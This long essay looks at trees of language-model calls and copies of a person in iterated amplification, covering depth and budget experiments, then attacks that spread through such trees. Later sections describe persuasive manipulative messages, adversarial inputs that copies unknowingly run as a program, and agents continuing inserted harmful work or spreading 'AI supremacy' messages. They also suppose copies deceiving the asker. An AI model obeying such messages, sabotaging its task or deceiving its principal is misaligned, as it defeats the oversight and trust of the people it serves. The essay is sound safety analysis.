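A tree of depth 6 would have taken Ought's participants more than 35 years, but a language model can fill one easily. Each place in the tree is a call, a single run of the model on a piece of text. Calls to the same model are identical workers, whereas Ought's participants differed from one another. A program can pause a call while others run, restart it from the same point and limit how much it writes. That limit, measured in tokens (words and word fragments), serves as the time budget. Researchers can therefore change the depth or the budget while keeping the task the same.

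Some of these systems closely resemble a consultation tree. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies one kind, in which a call can open a separate workspace for a sub-question. The call working there receives only that sub-question and returns only its answer.

The models in these tests are a poor match for copies of a person, though. A model has already been trained on the calculus textbook, so the tests hardly measure how hard it is to learn a subject within one time budget. It also makes many mistakes that people rarely make, such as returning a line of program code when the question asks for a number. And it lacks the values of the person who asked, which the copies in the definition are meant to supply. Newer models outperform nearly all the ones tested, so the differences between settings matter more than the scores.

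### How many steps to divide a choice into

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, derive the best number of steps for a line of reasoning. They treat a question as a choice among many possible answers. A model can choose in one step, or it can narrow the choice through a chain of thought, a series of written intermediate steps. They start from the premise that error grows with the number of options, *m*, as *m*^(2/*v*), where *v* is roughly the number of independent ways the questions vary.

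Suppose that *v* is 4, so the error grows with the square root of *m*, and a question has 4,096 possible answers. Choosing in one step gives a relative error of √4096 = 64. Choosing in two steps, with 64 options each, gives 2 × √64 = 16.

| Steps | Options at each step | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 64 |
| 2 | 64 | 16 |
| 3 | 16 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 | 11.3 |
| 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 12 | 2 | 17 |

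The error is smallest when each step has *e*^(*v*/2) options, or about 7.4 in this case. With *K* possible answers, that takes (2/*v*) ln *K* steps, or about seven for a million answers. Any further step adds more error than it removes. Questions with few possible answers are better answered in one step. With four possible answers, for example, splitting the choice into two steps raises the relative error from 2 to 2.8.

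The "tree" here consists of all the paths that one chain of thought could take, and the model follows only one of them, so these numbers don't give the best depth for a tree of copies. The result carries over only where copies narrow down an answer one after another.

Nadgir and colleagues trained small models on artificial logic puzzles, where they could set the number of steps and options. As predicted, longer chains hurt when each step already had few options and helped when it had many. They also told two existing models to reason at various lengths about school and competition mathematics. Errors were usually lowest at a medium length, but the hardest competition problems had no clear best length. They grouped the competition problems by difficulty in the way that gave the clearest signal, and don't consider the results definitive.

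The theory assumes that a model can recognise the plausible next steps and only has to pick the right one. It therefore doesn't cover the difficulty faced by the wind turbine engineers, who had no method to begin with. Nadgir and colleagues also doubt that it covers open-ended work such as creative writing.

### One step per call

The shortest possible budget allows each call only one step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, models that had to write out the whole solution almost always failed beyond five or six disks.

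Meyerson and colleagues gave each call the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. Several calls voted on each move, and the system accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead. The system used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, and completed the puzzle without a mistake.

Small steps helped in two ways. No call's input included a long history, so the error rate per call stayed about the same regardless of the number of disks. Votes on small steps also agree more often. If a call gets each step right 99% of the time, most answers that cover 1,000 steps contain an error, and the errors differ, so few of the answers match. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, a usable vote takes almost three times as much computation per step when each call covers 100 steps as when it covers one, and about 23,000 times as much when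 it covers 1,000.

The experiment also gives some idea of how often identical workers make the same mistake. In a trial on 10,000 random steps, the model answered each step twice and never got the same one wrong both times. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than would be expected if errors were independent, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding answers that were badly formatted or unusually long removed some of these shared errors. Shared errors were rare, but the instructions contained the rule for every move, so they may be more common in tasks without such instructions.

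Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found another reason to start each step afresh. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model in the comparison was more likely than not to have made a mistake. With 99% accuracy on every turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

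To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors in the history, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. Very large models stayed nearly perfect after a clean history, but errors lowered their accuracy too. Deleting the earlier turns reduced the effect. A copy in a tree gets the same protection if it receives only the current total, although it still starts from any mistake in that total.

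### A longer budget for each call

Besides short calls, another remedy is to use models that write out long reasoning before they answer, which developers call thinking. The thinking models that Sinha and colleagues tested were as accurate after a history full of errors as after an error-free one.

Written reasoning also let one call do much more. Sinha and colleagues asked models to add up the numbers assigned to many words in a single turn, and measured the largest batch each model could handle with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Taking a majority vote over several attempts brought only small gains, so adding copies helped much less than giving one copy more time.

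But longer reasoning can lower accuracy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, so its researchers built five tasks to find the conditions that cause one. These tasks show that extra reasoning can do harm, but not how often it does so on ordinary questions.

In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Every call in that comparison had the same token limit, so the difference doesn't show that longer budgets cause errors. The model probably wrote more because its reasoning had already gone wrong.

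Training also affects whether longer reasoning helps. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes an untrained model whose accuracy fell sharply when it reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning as well as correct answers, longer reasoning improved accuracy instead. When the training also penalized needless reasoning, accuracy peaked at 77.1% with only 35 to 40 tokens. Because training can reverse the decline, the decline is weak evidence that a person would judge worse after a month than after a day.

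### From one level of calls to three

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) measured accuracy at four depths in *Recursive Language Models*. Their system is close to a strong tree. A program stores a long text under a name that works as a pointer, and the model writes code to open parts of the text and call other models on them. At depth 0, the model can write code but cannot call other models. At depth 1, it can call models that answer directly. At greater depths, the models it calls can also write code and call other models.

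The four tasks were answering questions about a large codebase, finding answers spread across 1,000 documents, labelling and counting nearly every entry in a long list, and finding all pairs of entries that meet a condition. The table gives scores in per cent. In the pairs task, missing and wrong pairs both lower the score.

| Model and task | No code or calls | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
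|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, program code | 24 | 58 | 62 | 66 | 58 |
| GPT-5, documents | 0 | 88 | 91 | 92 | 92 |
| GPT-5, counting | 44 | 36 | 56 | 57 | 58 |
| GPT-5, pairs | 0 | 44 | 58 | 66 | 76 |
| Qwen3-Coder, program code | 20 | 66 | 56 | 54 | 44 |
| Qwen3-Coder, documents | 0 | 46 | 45 | 68 | 69 |
| Qwen3-Coder, counting | 36 | 44 | 48 | 26 | 32 |
| Qwen3-Coder, pairs | 0 | 17 | 23 | 19 | 21 |

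For GPT-5, most of the improvement on program code and documents came at depth 0, where the model could not make further calls. The texts were often too long for it to read at once, and pointers solved that problem. Extra levels helped most with comparing pairs of list items, where the number of comparisons grows with the square of the list's length.

Greater depth raised Qwen3-Coder's score on the documents but cut its score on program code by a third. Zhang and colleagues attribute its losses to mistakes in the code it writes, which its sub-calls also make. This agrees with the earlier calculation that a tree of careless workers gets worse as it grows.

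Some of the differences are too small to mean much. The counting task has 50 questions, so each is worth two points, and the pairs task has only 20 questions. The workers were also not identical, because GPT-5's sub-calls went to the cheaper GPT-5-mini.

Wang (2026) tested depth 2 with two other models in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, before Zhang and colleagues published results beyond depth 1. Depth 2 never did better than depth 1. One task was to find a phrase hidden in a long text, which both models did perfectly without any calls. DeepSeek v3.2 fell to 85% at depth 1 and 70% at depth 2, while the average time rose from 3.6 seconds to almost six minutes. In one case, it was asked to report the "magic numbers" mentioned in a text and instead listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics.

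Wang concluded that deeper recursion makes models overthink. The evidence is weak, since Wang ran 20 questions once per condition, and the fall from 85% to 70% is a difference of three questions. DeepSeek's rise from 0% to 42% on the counting task is no more reliable, because the zero came from badly formatted answers. GPT-5's steady rise on pairs shows that the conclusion does not hold for every model and task, though there is no reason to build a tree for a task that one call can already do.

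Theory suggests that much greater depths could matter. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that if each call can hold only a polynomial amount of text, deep recursion reaches EXP, as an unlimited weak tree does. With a constant number of levels, recursion reaches only PSPACE, the same as a single model that repeatedly summarises its notes. That is still more than the P of a constant-depth tree of copies, because a call can repeatedly hand its work to a fresh call without adding a level. Three levels are far too few to test these results.

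### Dividing a fixed budget among a team

A deeper tree may score better simply because it does more work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to rule this out by giving single models and small teams the same maximum total number of reasoning rounds, so each team member had fewer rounds than a model working alone. The study covered 260 combinations of model, task and team structure.

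In financial analysis, the average success rate was 35% for single models and 63% for teams in which one model directed the others. Such a team is roughly a tree of depth 1. Team members could study company filings, news and operations separately, and the director then combined their findings.

In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, the same structure cut the success rate from 57% to 28%. A single model could make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. A team assigned one member to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft, although the first two jobs took almost no work. The members used up their rounds on messages. When the members worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them, the success rate was 17%.

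Across all the tasks, teams did about as well as single models on average. They tended to do worse on tasks where a single model already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

Kim and colleagues also report that errors multiply by 17.2 when members work separately, but only by 4.4 under a director. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the rate of failure. The share of failed tasks rose only by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. Error multiplication also did not predict success once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams. A director who checks replies probably still helps. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models a similar threshold, above which errors spread faster than a team corrects them.

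### Who chooses the split

The Minecraft teams failed partly because they divided the work badly. Zhang and colleagues tested how much the division matters on a set of long reasoning problems, using GPT-5.2 with one level of calls. The model solved 39% of the problems on its own, 51% with sub-calls, and 66% with sub-calls and hints on how to divide each problem. In mathematics, sub-calls alone lowered the score from 26% to 6%, and adding the hints raised it to 32%. The depth was the same with and without hints, so a low score at a given depth may only mean that nobody found a good way to split the task.

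Many of the successes depend on a split of the task that a person supplied. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, every call's instructions included the strategy, so the calls only had to carry it out. Meyerson and colleagues have also tried using calls to propose and vote on the splits. They report promising results, but only from preliminary work on multiplying large numbers.

The first experiments with iterated amplification also avoided the problem. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) trained models on five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. A hand-written program replaced the person, splitting each question and combining the model's replies.

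The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed only tens of thousands of example splits, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Christiano and colleagues said these results did not show whether people can divide interesting real tasks.

Another researcher later began adding overseer failures to the same system, to find out whether repeated rounds of training would make these failures more or less common. This would have tested whether amplification needs something like Christiano's voting scheme, but the researcher left the field after initial experiments with a tiny model on easy tasks.

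### Tasks with known answers

Voting on the Towers of Hanoi works because there is one correct move. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, by Watts and Sokol, studies a form of checking that allows for many good answers. In one test, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, and GPT-4o-mini gave a wrong answer 62% of the time. Six more calls to the same model then judged each answer, and the system tried again unless at least four approved. This reduced the error rate to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost. In another test, the same arrangement cut the rate at which a chatbot revealed a password from 22% to 3.2%.

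Watts and Sokol estimate that enough checkers could reduce errors to one in a trillion. But this works only if checkers approve some good answer more often than every bad one, so, as with voting, adding checkers doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. Watts and Sokol could look for such mistakes because they knew the solution to the problem and the password.

Nearly all the tests on language models rely on known correct answers, both to score the results and to choose the settings. Meyerson and colleagues, for example, measured the error rate on sample moves before deciding how many votes to require. Researchers have no such answers for a question like how much a person owes to strangers, so they cannot tune the depth or budget by counting mistakes.

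Anyone choosing a depth limit and time per copy would have to reason from tasks that seem similar, and the best settings differ greatly between tasks. One-step calls did best when somebody had already written down the rule for each step, and extra levels helped accurate models go through many separate items. Long calls could carry out hundreds of dependent steps, while dividing a fixed budget among a team ruined plans in which each step depended on the one before. Questions of value rarely come with a rule for each step, and the relevant considerations often depend on one another. If either group of tasks is a guide, it is probably the tasks with dependent steps, which favour more time per copy, but none of these experiments tested a question of value.

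## How manipulative messages enter and spread

An attack, in Christiano's sense, is a message that makes a copy stop cooperating with whoever asked the question. The copy may then lie, hold something back or sabotage the work, whereas a copy who makes a mistake is still trying to help. A misleading philosophical argument or blackmail could be an attack. Voting gives no protection against a message that works on every copy.

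### Where an attack can enter

The original question can contain an attack, even one that nobody designed. Someone who uses the tree to work out what they think has no reason to attack it. But if the tree judges an AI system's work, the question includes that work, and training rewards the system for whatever the tree approves of. Christiano expects that optimizing hard for a person's approval will lead to cases where that person's judgment is unreasonable.

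Copies can also come across an attack in outside material. In 2022, a philosophy student imagined a copy who runs a program that searches for proofs. The program returns an apparently valid proof that someone will simulate the copy and torture him unless he gives a certain answer. The student thought a careful researcher could resist ordinary propaganda but might give in to a threat in which he could find no error. A commenter added that an opponent with a powerful AI could search for a text that looks harmless but leads some copy deep in the tree to write a dangerous question.

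Finally, the copies can produce an attack themselves, without bad intentions. Another commenter on the student's essay imagined a copy who is asked for the capital of France and knows that only the answer "42" will save the world. A good person would write "42", so a faithful copy would too. On this view, a tree might deceive the person who asked *because* its copies share that person's values. That would be a problem for a definition of idealized judgment, because the answer would show what the person would choose to say, which could differ from what they had concluded.

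Adding levels does not change the original question, but it adds copies, any of which may read or invent something dangerous. If each copy asks ten sub-questions, each new level has ten times as many copies as the one above it. A longer time budget lets each copy read and invent more.

### Answers that spread because they persuade

John Wentworth described how a copy far down the tree could ignore its question and instead reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, with an argument for why. Each copy above passes the argument on if it is persuasive, so being true helps an argument spread only to the extent that it makes the argument more persuasive.

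A very large tree would produce many such messages. Copies would have to choose which to pass up, so the message that reached the top could be the most persuasive of an enormous number. Wentworth stressed that this selection happens even if every copy means well. He also expected copies to reflexively leave out evidence against their own answers, as people generally do, and answers without that evidence would probably spread further.

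A simple calculation illustrates how much depends on the readers. Suppose that each copy at the bottom writes such a message with probability *q*, and that each copy above passes it on with probability *s*. A tree of depth *d* has *b*^*d* copies at the bottom, and a message must get past *d* readers to be in the final answer. The expected number that do so is

*q* × *b*^*d* × *s*^*d* = *q*(*bs*)^*d*.

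With *b* = 10, each added level halves the number if *s* = 0.05 (*bs* = 0.5) and doubles it if *s* = 0.2 (*bs* = 2). These values are invented, and the formula treats every message as equally persuasive.

Honest mistakes that nobody catches follow the same arithmetic, but the assumption of equal chances is much less plausible for persuasive messages. The readers are all copies of the same person, so an argument that persuades one will probably persuade the next. Suppose instead that one message in 20 persuades every copy and the others persuade none. The first copy to read a message still passes it on 5% of the time, but every later reader then passes it on too. The table shows how many messages would reach the final answer per million questions, with *b* = 10 and *q* = 0.001.

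| Depth | Each reader passes on 5% | Each reader passes on 20% | One message in 20 persuades everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 3 | 125 | 8,000 | 50,000 |
| 6 | 16 | 64,000 | 50,000,000 |

The first and last cases would look the same in a test with one level of readers. At depth 6, the last case produces an average of 50 messages per question, so the top copy would have to choose among them, much as Wentworth described.

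Another researcher considered a tree in which each copy has two weeks and tried to guess which messages would last. A pattern of flashing lights that makes viewers reproduce it exactly would soon die out, because a small copying error would ruin it. A message lasts longer if people naturally restore the parts that get lost. The researcher's candidates were ordinary: a way of framing the problem, a very sad tone, a joke that people want to share, and a seductive conspiracy theory. Some of these can also pass down the tree, since a copy who receives a gloomy question may write gloomy sub-questions.

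Manipulative messages are a particular problem for questions of value. Someone who wants to test their outlook fairly might ask the tree for the arguments most likely to change it. The researcher expected such a search to bring up the messages that spread best, which may not be the best arguments. Two weeks per copy did not seem long enough to prevent this.

Another participant in the discussion with Wentworth suggested that the tree is vulnerable mainly because its copies rarely test their ideas against the world. Wentworth agreed that he would be much more optimistic if the copies could run experiments. He also doubted that persuasive messages would cripple a society of copies of himself, because those copies would be watching for them. But he didn't fully trust this judgment, since most people would probably expect the same of their own copies, and he thought most of them would be wrong.

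### Splitting questions until they are too simple to attack

Christiano's main defence against attacks, security amplification, needs more levels. It aims to combine copies into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. Let *k*ᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack that works on a single copy, and *k*⁰ the complexity of questions too simple to split further. If *k*⁰ is less than *k*ᴬ, the group can split a complicated question until every piece is too simple to contain an attack. The simplest attack on the group must then be more complicated than the simplest attack on an individual. If such a group replaces each copy, the next group should be harder still to attack, and so on.

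To measure complexity, Christiano imagines choosing a question at random. He might write down random characters, think of something in his own life, or flip coins to work his way through a hierarchy of topics. Half of the time, he would first choose some other question at random and then take one of the sub-questions that come up in answering it. If µ(*Q*) is the probability that he ends up with question *Q*, its complexity is

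*k*(*Q*) = −log µ(*Q*).

Using logarithms to base 2, a question he would come up with once in a thousand tries has a complexity of about 10 bits, and one he would come up with once in a million tries has about 20 bits.

A sub-question is simpler than the original if it could have come from many different questions. "When did it happen?" could be part of asking whether some event caused the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. If each question has *N* sub-questions, and *Q*′ is a sub-question of *Q*₁, *Q*₂ and so on, then

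µ(*Q*′) ≥ (µ(*Q*₁) + µ(*Q*₂) + …)/2*N*.

The formula includes the 2 because Christiano picks a sub-question only half of the time. With *N* = 16, it divides the sum by 32. If 1,024 equally likely questions lead to *Q*′, then *Q*′ is at least 32 times as likely as each of them, which makes it at least 5 bits simpler. If only 20 do, the formula doesn't guarantee that *Q*′ is simpler. So a good sub-question doesn't reveal which question led to it. In Ought's multiplication, the copy who received 300 × 5019 could not tell whether the first number had been 351 or 362.

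Christiano then asked how simple a question must be to be safe. A person who writes a test question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce two million. He guessed that people aiming for dangerous questions would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as by chance, so the ten could do the equivalent of checking something like 100 million random questions. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions contain no attack on a careful person, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He didn't know where between those two numbers attacks would begin to appear.

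In bits, those two numbers are about 27 and 100. If each level made questions 5 bits simpler, it would take 15 levels to get from 100 to 27. A tree of depth 3 would only get down to 85, so its bottom copies would still have to read questions complex enough to contain an attack. The figure of 5 bits is only an example, but if copies use extra levels to make the pieces smaller, a deeper tree is safer, and a strict depth limit removes that protection.

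Christiano was sure his definition of complexity was not the right one and hoped someone would improve it. The method also needs a person who is already fairly hard to attack. If ordinary questions often made the person fail, splitting the questions would not help. A group of honest copies may also act dishonestly as a whole. One reason he gave was that messages compete to spread through the group, which is Wentworth's problem. He thought applying the same method to whole groups could probably solve it, but he lacked the tools to analyse it.

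His other reason was that harmless steps can add up to a harmful result. Suppose one copy describes what the user wants, and another works out which action best fits that description. If the description is slightly wrong, the second copy may find an action that fits it perfectly but is terrible for the user.

### Reading a message without seeing it

A copy who has to read a whole task before splitting it is still exposed to any manipulative message the task contains. Christiano proposed a procedure called meta-execution, which uses the pointers of strong HCH so that no copy reads the whole input. To read a line of text, for example, a copy could ask for the first character and then for a pointer to the rest. If necessary, copies can reduce any answer to a series of yes-or-no questions.

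Christiano tried meta-execution on three imaginary attacks. In one, a person stops cooperating whenever they read or even think of the phrase "not playing solitaire". One copy could see only the word "not", another only "playing", and others would work out how the meanings combine. A copy might still happen to think of the phrase, so the copies would vary their wording at random to make that hard for an attacker to arrange.

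Another attack is an argument that is more convincing than it should be. Instead of reading it, a copy could ask other copies whether conclusion #1 follows from premises #2 and #3, and then look at the list of steps they accepted. If one step is misleading, more copies can split it further. But an argument might seem sound when a copy reads it, when a copy reviews how others judged it, and at every further level of review. No amount of splitting would stop such an argument. Christiano had trouble thinking of a wrong argument with this property, and wasn't sure that one should be called an attack.

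The last example is a question that triggers a bad intuition, such as a thought experiment about torture that makes people panic. Copies cannot break an intuition into parts, but they can ask other copies many versions of the question, look for reasons to distrust the reaction, and treat it as one piece of evidence among several.

Christiano tested meta-execution in his own programming project and became more optimistic about it, though he was unsure whether it was practical. He later added a note to his proposal saying that the general approach still seemed plausible to him, but that meta-execution could not work on its own.

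### Limits on time and limits on material

William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, pointed out that people pictured the person in Christiano's scheme in two different ways. The high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, and can read as much of the material as time allows. The low-bandwidth overseer can receive only messages from a fixed, finite set, and has to pass everything else on unread.

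Saunders also calculated that a set of 10⁸ messages is enough for about ten words of typical English, or for any two words from a vocabulary of 10,000. A set of 10³⁰ allows about 38 words of typical English. By Christiano's estimate, then, a ten-word message is probably safe but a 38-word message probably is not.

A short time budget limits reading far less than this. A person can read 4,000 words in 15 minutes, which is 400 times the safe amount. A time limit alone would hold a copy to 38 words only if it were about nine seconds. By this standard, 15-minute copies and month-long copies are both high-bandwidth, and either could read an attack of several pages.

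Conversely, a low-bandwidth copy could think about its ten words for a month. It would be safe from long messages, but it could still convince itself of many things in that time. Protecting copies from what they read therefore requires limiting the material, and a separate limit on time is needed if long thinking is also a concern.

Limits on message size and thinking time both affect how hard it is to test the copies. If only 10⁸ messages are possible, a table of the person's reply to each one could replace the person, as Saunders noted, and others could inspect the table before using it. At 30 seconds per reply, filling it in would take one person about 400 years of full-time work, which is a large but possible project. It would take 12,500 years at 15 minutes per reply, and 400,000 years at a working day per reply. Brief thinking therefore makes small messages easier to test, but it does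 not make long messages safe.

Saunders warned that combining the appeal of the high-bandwidth version with the security of the low-bandwidth version makes people too confident in both. The high-bandwidth version sounds plausible because it resembles people working together, who keep the common sense that comes from seeing a whole problem. But if one copy goes wrong, it can easily corrupt others, and a larger tree has more copies that might go wrong. Saunders read Christiano as confident in the low-bandwidth version, which gives up much of that common sense.

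### Attacks that no copy can see

In 2018 Christiano offered a prize for the best criticism of his approach. One entrant argued that keeping messages small protects the individual copies but not the tree as a whole. A tree that uses meta-execution can in principle carry out any computation, so an attacker could try to write an input that the copies run as a program. Each copy would do one innocent step, but together they would produce an output that none of them would have approved.

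The entrant compared this to a known attack on computers, in which the attacker adds no code to a program but makes it run pieces of its existing code in a new order. A search for foreign code therefore finds nothing. Hubinger's proof about strong trees shows how the same thing could happen in a tree. Each copy reads a few cells of a tape, applies a rule and passes on a pointer. If the tape contains a harmful program, the copies will run it, and none of them will see enough of it to object.

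Saunders added that if the designers accept that harmful inputs exist and merely hope they are rare, small messages may make those inputs harder for the tree to detect. The entrant concluded that the whole system loses whatever security each copy gains.

That conclusion goes too far. In the proof, the copies are told to simulate a machine, but an attacker would have to get sensible people to treat an ordinary question that way. Ought's experiment with film reviews does partly support the point about noticing. Judges accepted a false claim because the clues against it were scattered through text they never saw. Nobody had planned this, but an attacker could scatter the evidence on purpose.

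The designers could assign some copies to look for signs of an attack across the whole tree. The philosophy student suggested pairing every copy with a second one who reads its work, which would roughly double the work. But a copy who reads enough to recognise a long attack could also fall for it. Someone also has to read the final answer. If that person reads an ordinary page of text, a persuasive argument can reach them at full length, even if every copy in the tree passed it on without opening it.

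### More time to check, or more time to be won over

A longer time budget can make a copy easier or harder to manipulate, depending on how the copy uses it. A message that claims to be urgent works best on a reader in a hurry. With more time, a copy could ask for the evidence, put the same question to other copies in different words, or have someone look for counterarguments without showing them the message. Five such checks at a minute and a half each would take 7.5 minutes, which is more than the 7 useful minutes a 15-minute copy has, but only a small part of the 52 an hour-long copy has.

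More time also allows a longer conversation. The student hoped that short messages would be safe, since few people have changed their values because of something the length of a tweet. A commenter replied that the first message only has to make the reader ask a question whose answer takes the argument a step further. A copy might get through one such exchange in ten minutes, or hundreds in a month.

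Giving each copy an hour instead of ten minutes is safer when an argument contains a mistake that a careful reader could find in an hour. Most flawed arguments that well-meaning copies produce by accident are probably like this. If someone with far greater abilities has designed the text to survive inspection, extra time mainly gives the reader longer to be convinced. A time budget also normally applies to every copy, so readers with a month face arguments whose authors had a month to polish them, and it isn't obvious that the extra time makes the readers safer.

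The rule copies follow for messages they cannot check may matter more than their time budget. If copies dismiss every surprising claim they have no time to verify, *s* is low even with ten-minute budgets, but they also reject some true answers. Ought's judges, for example, accepted very few false claims but rejected more than half of the true ones.

The student proposed a stricter rule, under which copies would refuse political questions and questions about how to respond to threats and bargains. A commenter objected that the tree could then not help people with moral and social progress. That loss may be acceptable if the tree only has to do technical research, but if the tree is supposed to define a person's idealized judgment, the rule would exclude many of the questions that made the definition worth having.

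### Messages that spread between AI agents

Researchers have begun to measure this kind of spread between AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as running programs or sending messages. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) studies trees of agents, in which each agent calls others below it and treats the one that called it as its user. An agent that has accepted a harmful instruction can therefore pass it down with a user's authority. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "cascading infection" for malicious instructions that spread when agents communicate or hand over work, and warns that an agent may alter the instructions as it passes them on.

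Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing Wentworth's worry in *Mind Viruses*, because their messages spread by persuasion. They had a language model write and repeatedly revise messages promoting an idea, and kept the versions that spread best. Some ideas were harmless, such as a love of whales, and others harmful, such as the supremacy of AI over humans. In one experiment, a single agent tried to win over five others working on a programming project. In another, agents met in pairs, forgot the conversation except for what they had saved in files, and then met new agents.

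If an agent has probability *p* of winning over each agent it meets, the message tends to grow exponentially once each agent meets more than 1/*p* others. This is the same threshold as *bs* = 1 in the illustration above, where a message with a one-in-five chance at each step grows if *b* is more than five. In a network, *b* is the number of agents a message can reach, but for an answer travelling up a tree, it is the number of places where a message might start, because each copy reports to only one other.

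Most of the results are reassuring for shallow and careful trees. The messages spread poorly when they had to go through one agent to reach the rest of the team. Harmful ideas spread less than harmless ones, and more capable models were generally better at resisting the messages. A brief warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune to them. Papadopoulos and colleagues judged the risk real but currently limited.

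One result supports Wentworth, however. Over many meetings, some messages kept spreading just as well while their content changed into whatever agents were willing to repeat. For example, a message about American dominance became a concern for the stability of the computer system that the agents ran on.

In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how agents respond to harmful work that someone else appears to have started. On normal tasks, the agents took prohibited actions in 0–5% of cases. When the researchers inserted a record of harmful work in progress and told the agents to continue, the rate rose to 40–95%. That rate was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers asked for the same harmful action directly. The records were artificial, and the experiment tested only a single handover, so it does not show that harmful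 conduct would spread through a whole group by itself.

The finding matters for time budgets because a very short budget often means that a new worker has to continue from someone else's notes. If people are at all like these agents, a worker who would refuse to start a bad plan might still continue one that is half finished. A copy whose clock stops while it waits doesn't have to work from someone else's notes.

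Wu and colleagues explain spread as a balance between agents taking up harmful conduct and agents recovering from it. *From Spark to Fire* offers some evidence that simple models of spread are reasonable. In its experiment, a simple model could fit how many agents repeated a planted codeword over five rounds, in teams of five connected in a star, in a chain or all to one another. But five agents are very few, and repeating a codeword is much easier than accepting an argument.

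The rates are probably a poor guide to how people would behave. Developers train language models to follow written instructions, while a person who finds an order in the middle of a document will usually wonder how it got there. The comparisons may apply better to people, since they too can be warned in advance and can be slow to question work already under way.

Suspicion also has drawbacks in both cases. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which defences that slowed the spread of malicious instructions also made agents worse at working together. In a tree, copies who dismissed every reply that ignored their question would stop the messages Wentworth described, but they would also dismiss a copy who correctly reported that the person at the top had asked the wrong question.

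## Whether short, shallow trees still reflect

A tree might make few mistakes and resist every attack, yet still return only the opinion the person started with. That would be good enough for multiplication, but people sometimes change their minds when they think a moral question through, and a definition of idealized judgment has to allow for that. Philosophers have tried to say what thinking something through involves. Their accounts mostly weren't written with trees of copies in mind, but they give a standard for judging the tree.

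### What idealized judgment involves

In 1971 the political philosopher John Rawls described a method called reflective equilibrium. A person starts with considered judgments, meaning those they made while well informed, calm and with nothing to gain from the answer, and looks for general principles that fit them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, the person can revise either one, and they keep making revisions until the principles and judgments agree. For example, someone who thinks the best world is the one with the highest average happiness might notice that this principle implies that adding people in agony improves a world where everyone else is in worse agony. They can then give up the principle or accept the result.

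In the standard version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and theories from fields such as psychology and economics. All of the person's views that bear on the question should end up fitting together. Nobody can fully achieve this, but it can guide more modest efforts. Philosophers disagree about how far the person may move from their starting judgments. Some give those judgments a weak priority, while Michael DePaul allows for something like a conversion to the worldview of Marx or Nietzsche.

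Full-information accounts define what is good for a person as what they would want if they knew enough. In 1979, Richard Brandt proposed testing a person's desires by having them consider the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly, to see which desires remain. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows how these accounts come to require more than information. Someone may want a drug only because they don't know its long-term effects, so they need to know the facts. They also need the ability to understand them, experience of every life open to them, and rationality.

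By then the informed self may have little in common with the actual one. If an uneducated labourer's informed self has learned to love proving theorems, a hard theorem wouldn't necessarily improve the labourer's life. Peter Railton therefore asked what the informed self would want the actual self to want.

Under Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, people should also be more like the people they wish they were. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this family of views in *On the limits of idealized values*. On most of these views, the person gains concepts and experiences they lack, revises principles and judgments in light of each other, and eventually weighs everything in one mind. A tree can divide some of this work much more easily than the rest.

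### Checking beliefs against one another

Copies can divide up the work of finding conflicts between beliefs well. Carlsmith's example is Giovanni, who believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that the two cases don't differ in any morally relevant way. Any two of these beliefs are compatible, but all three are not, and a copy who sees all three can notice this in a minute.

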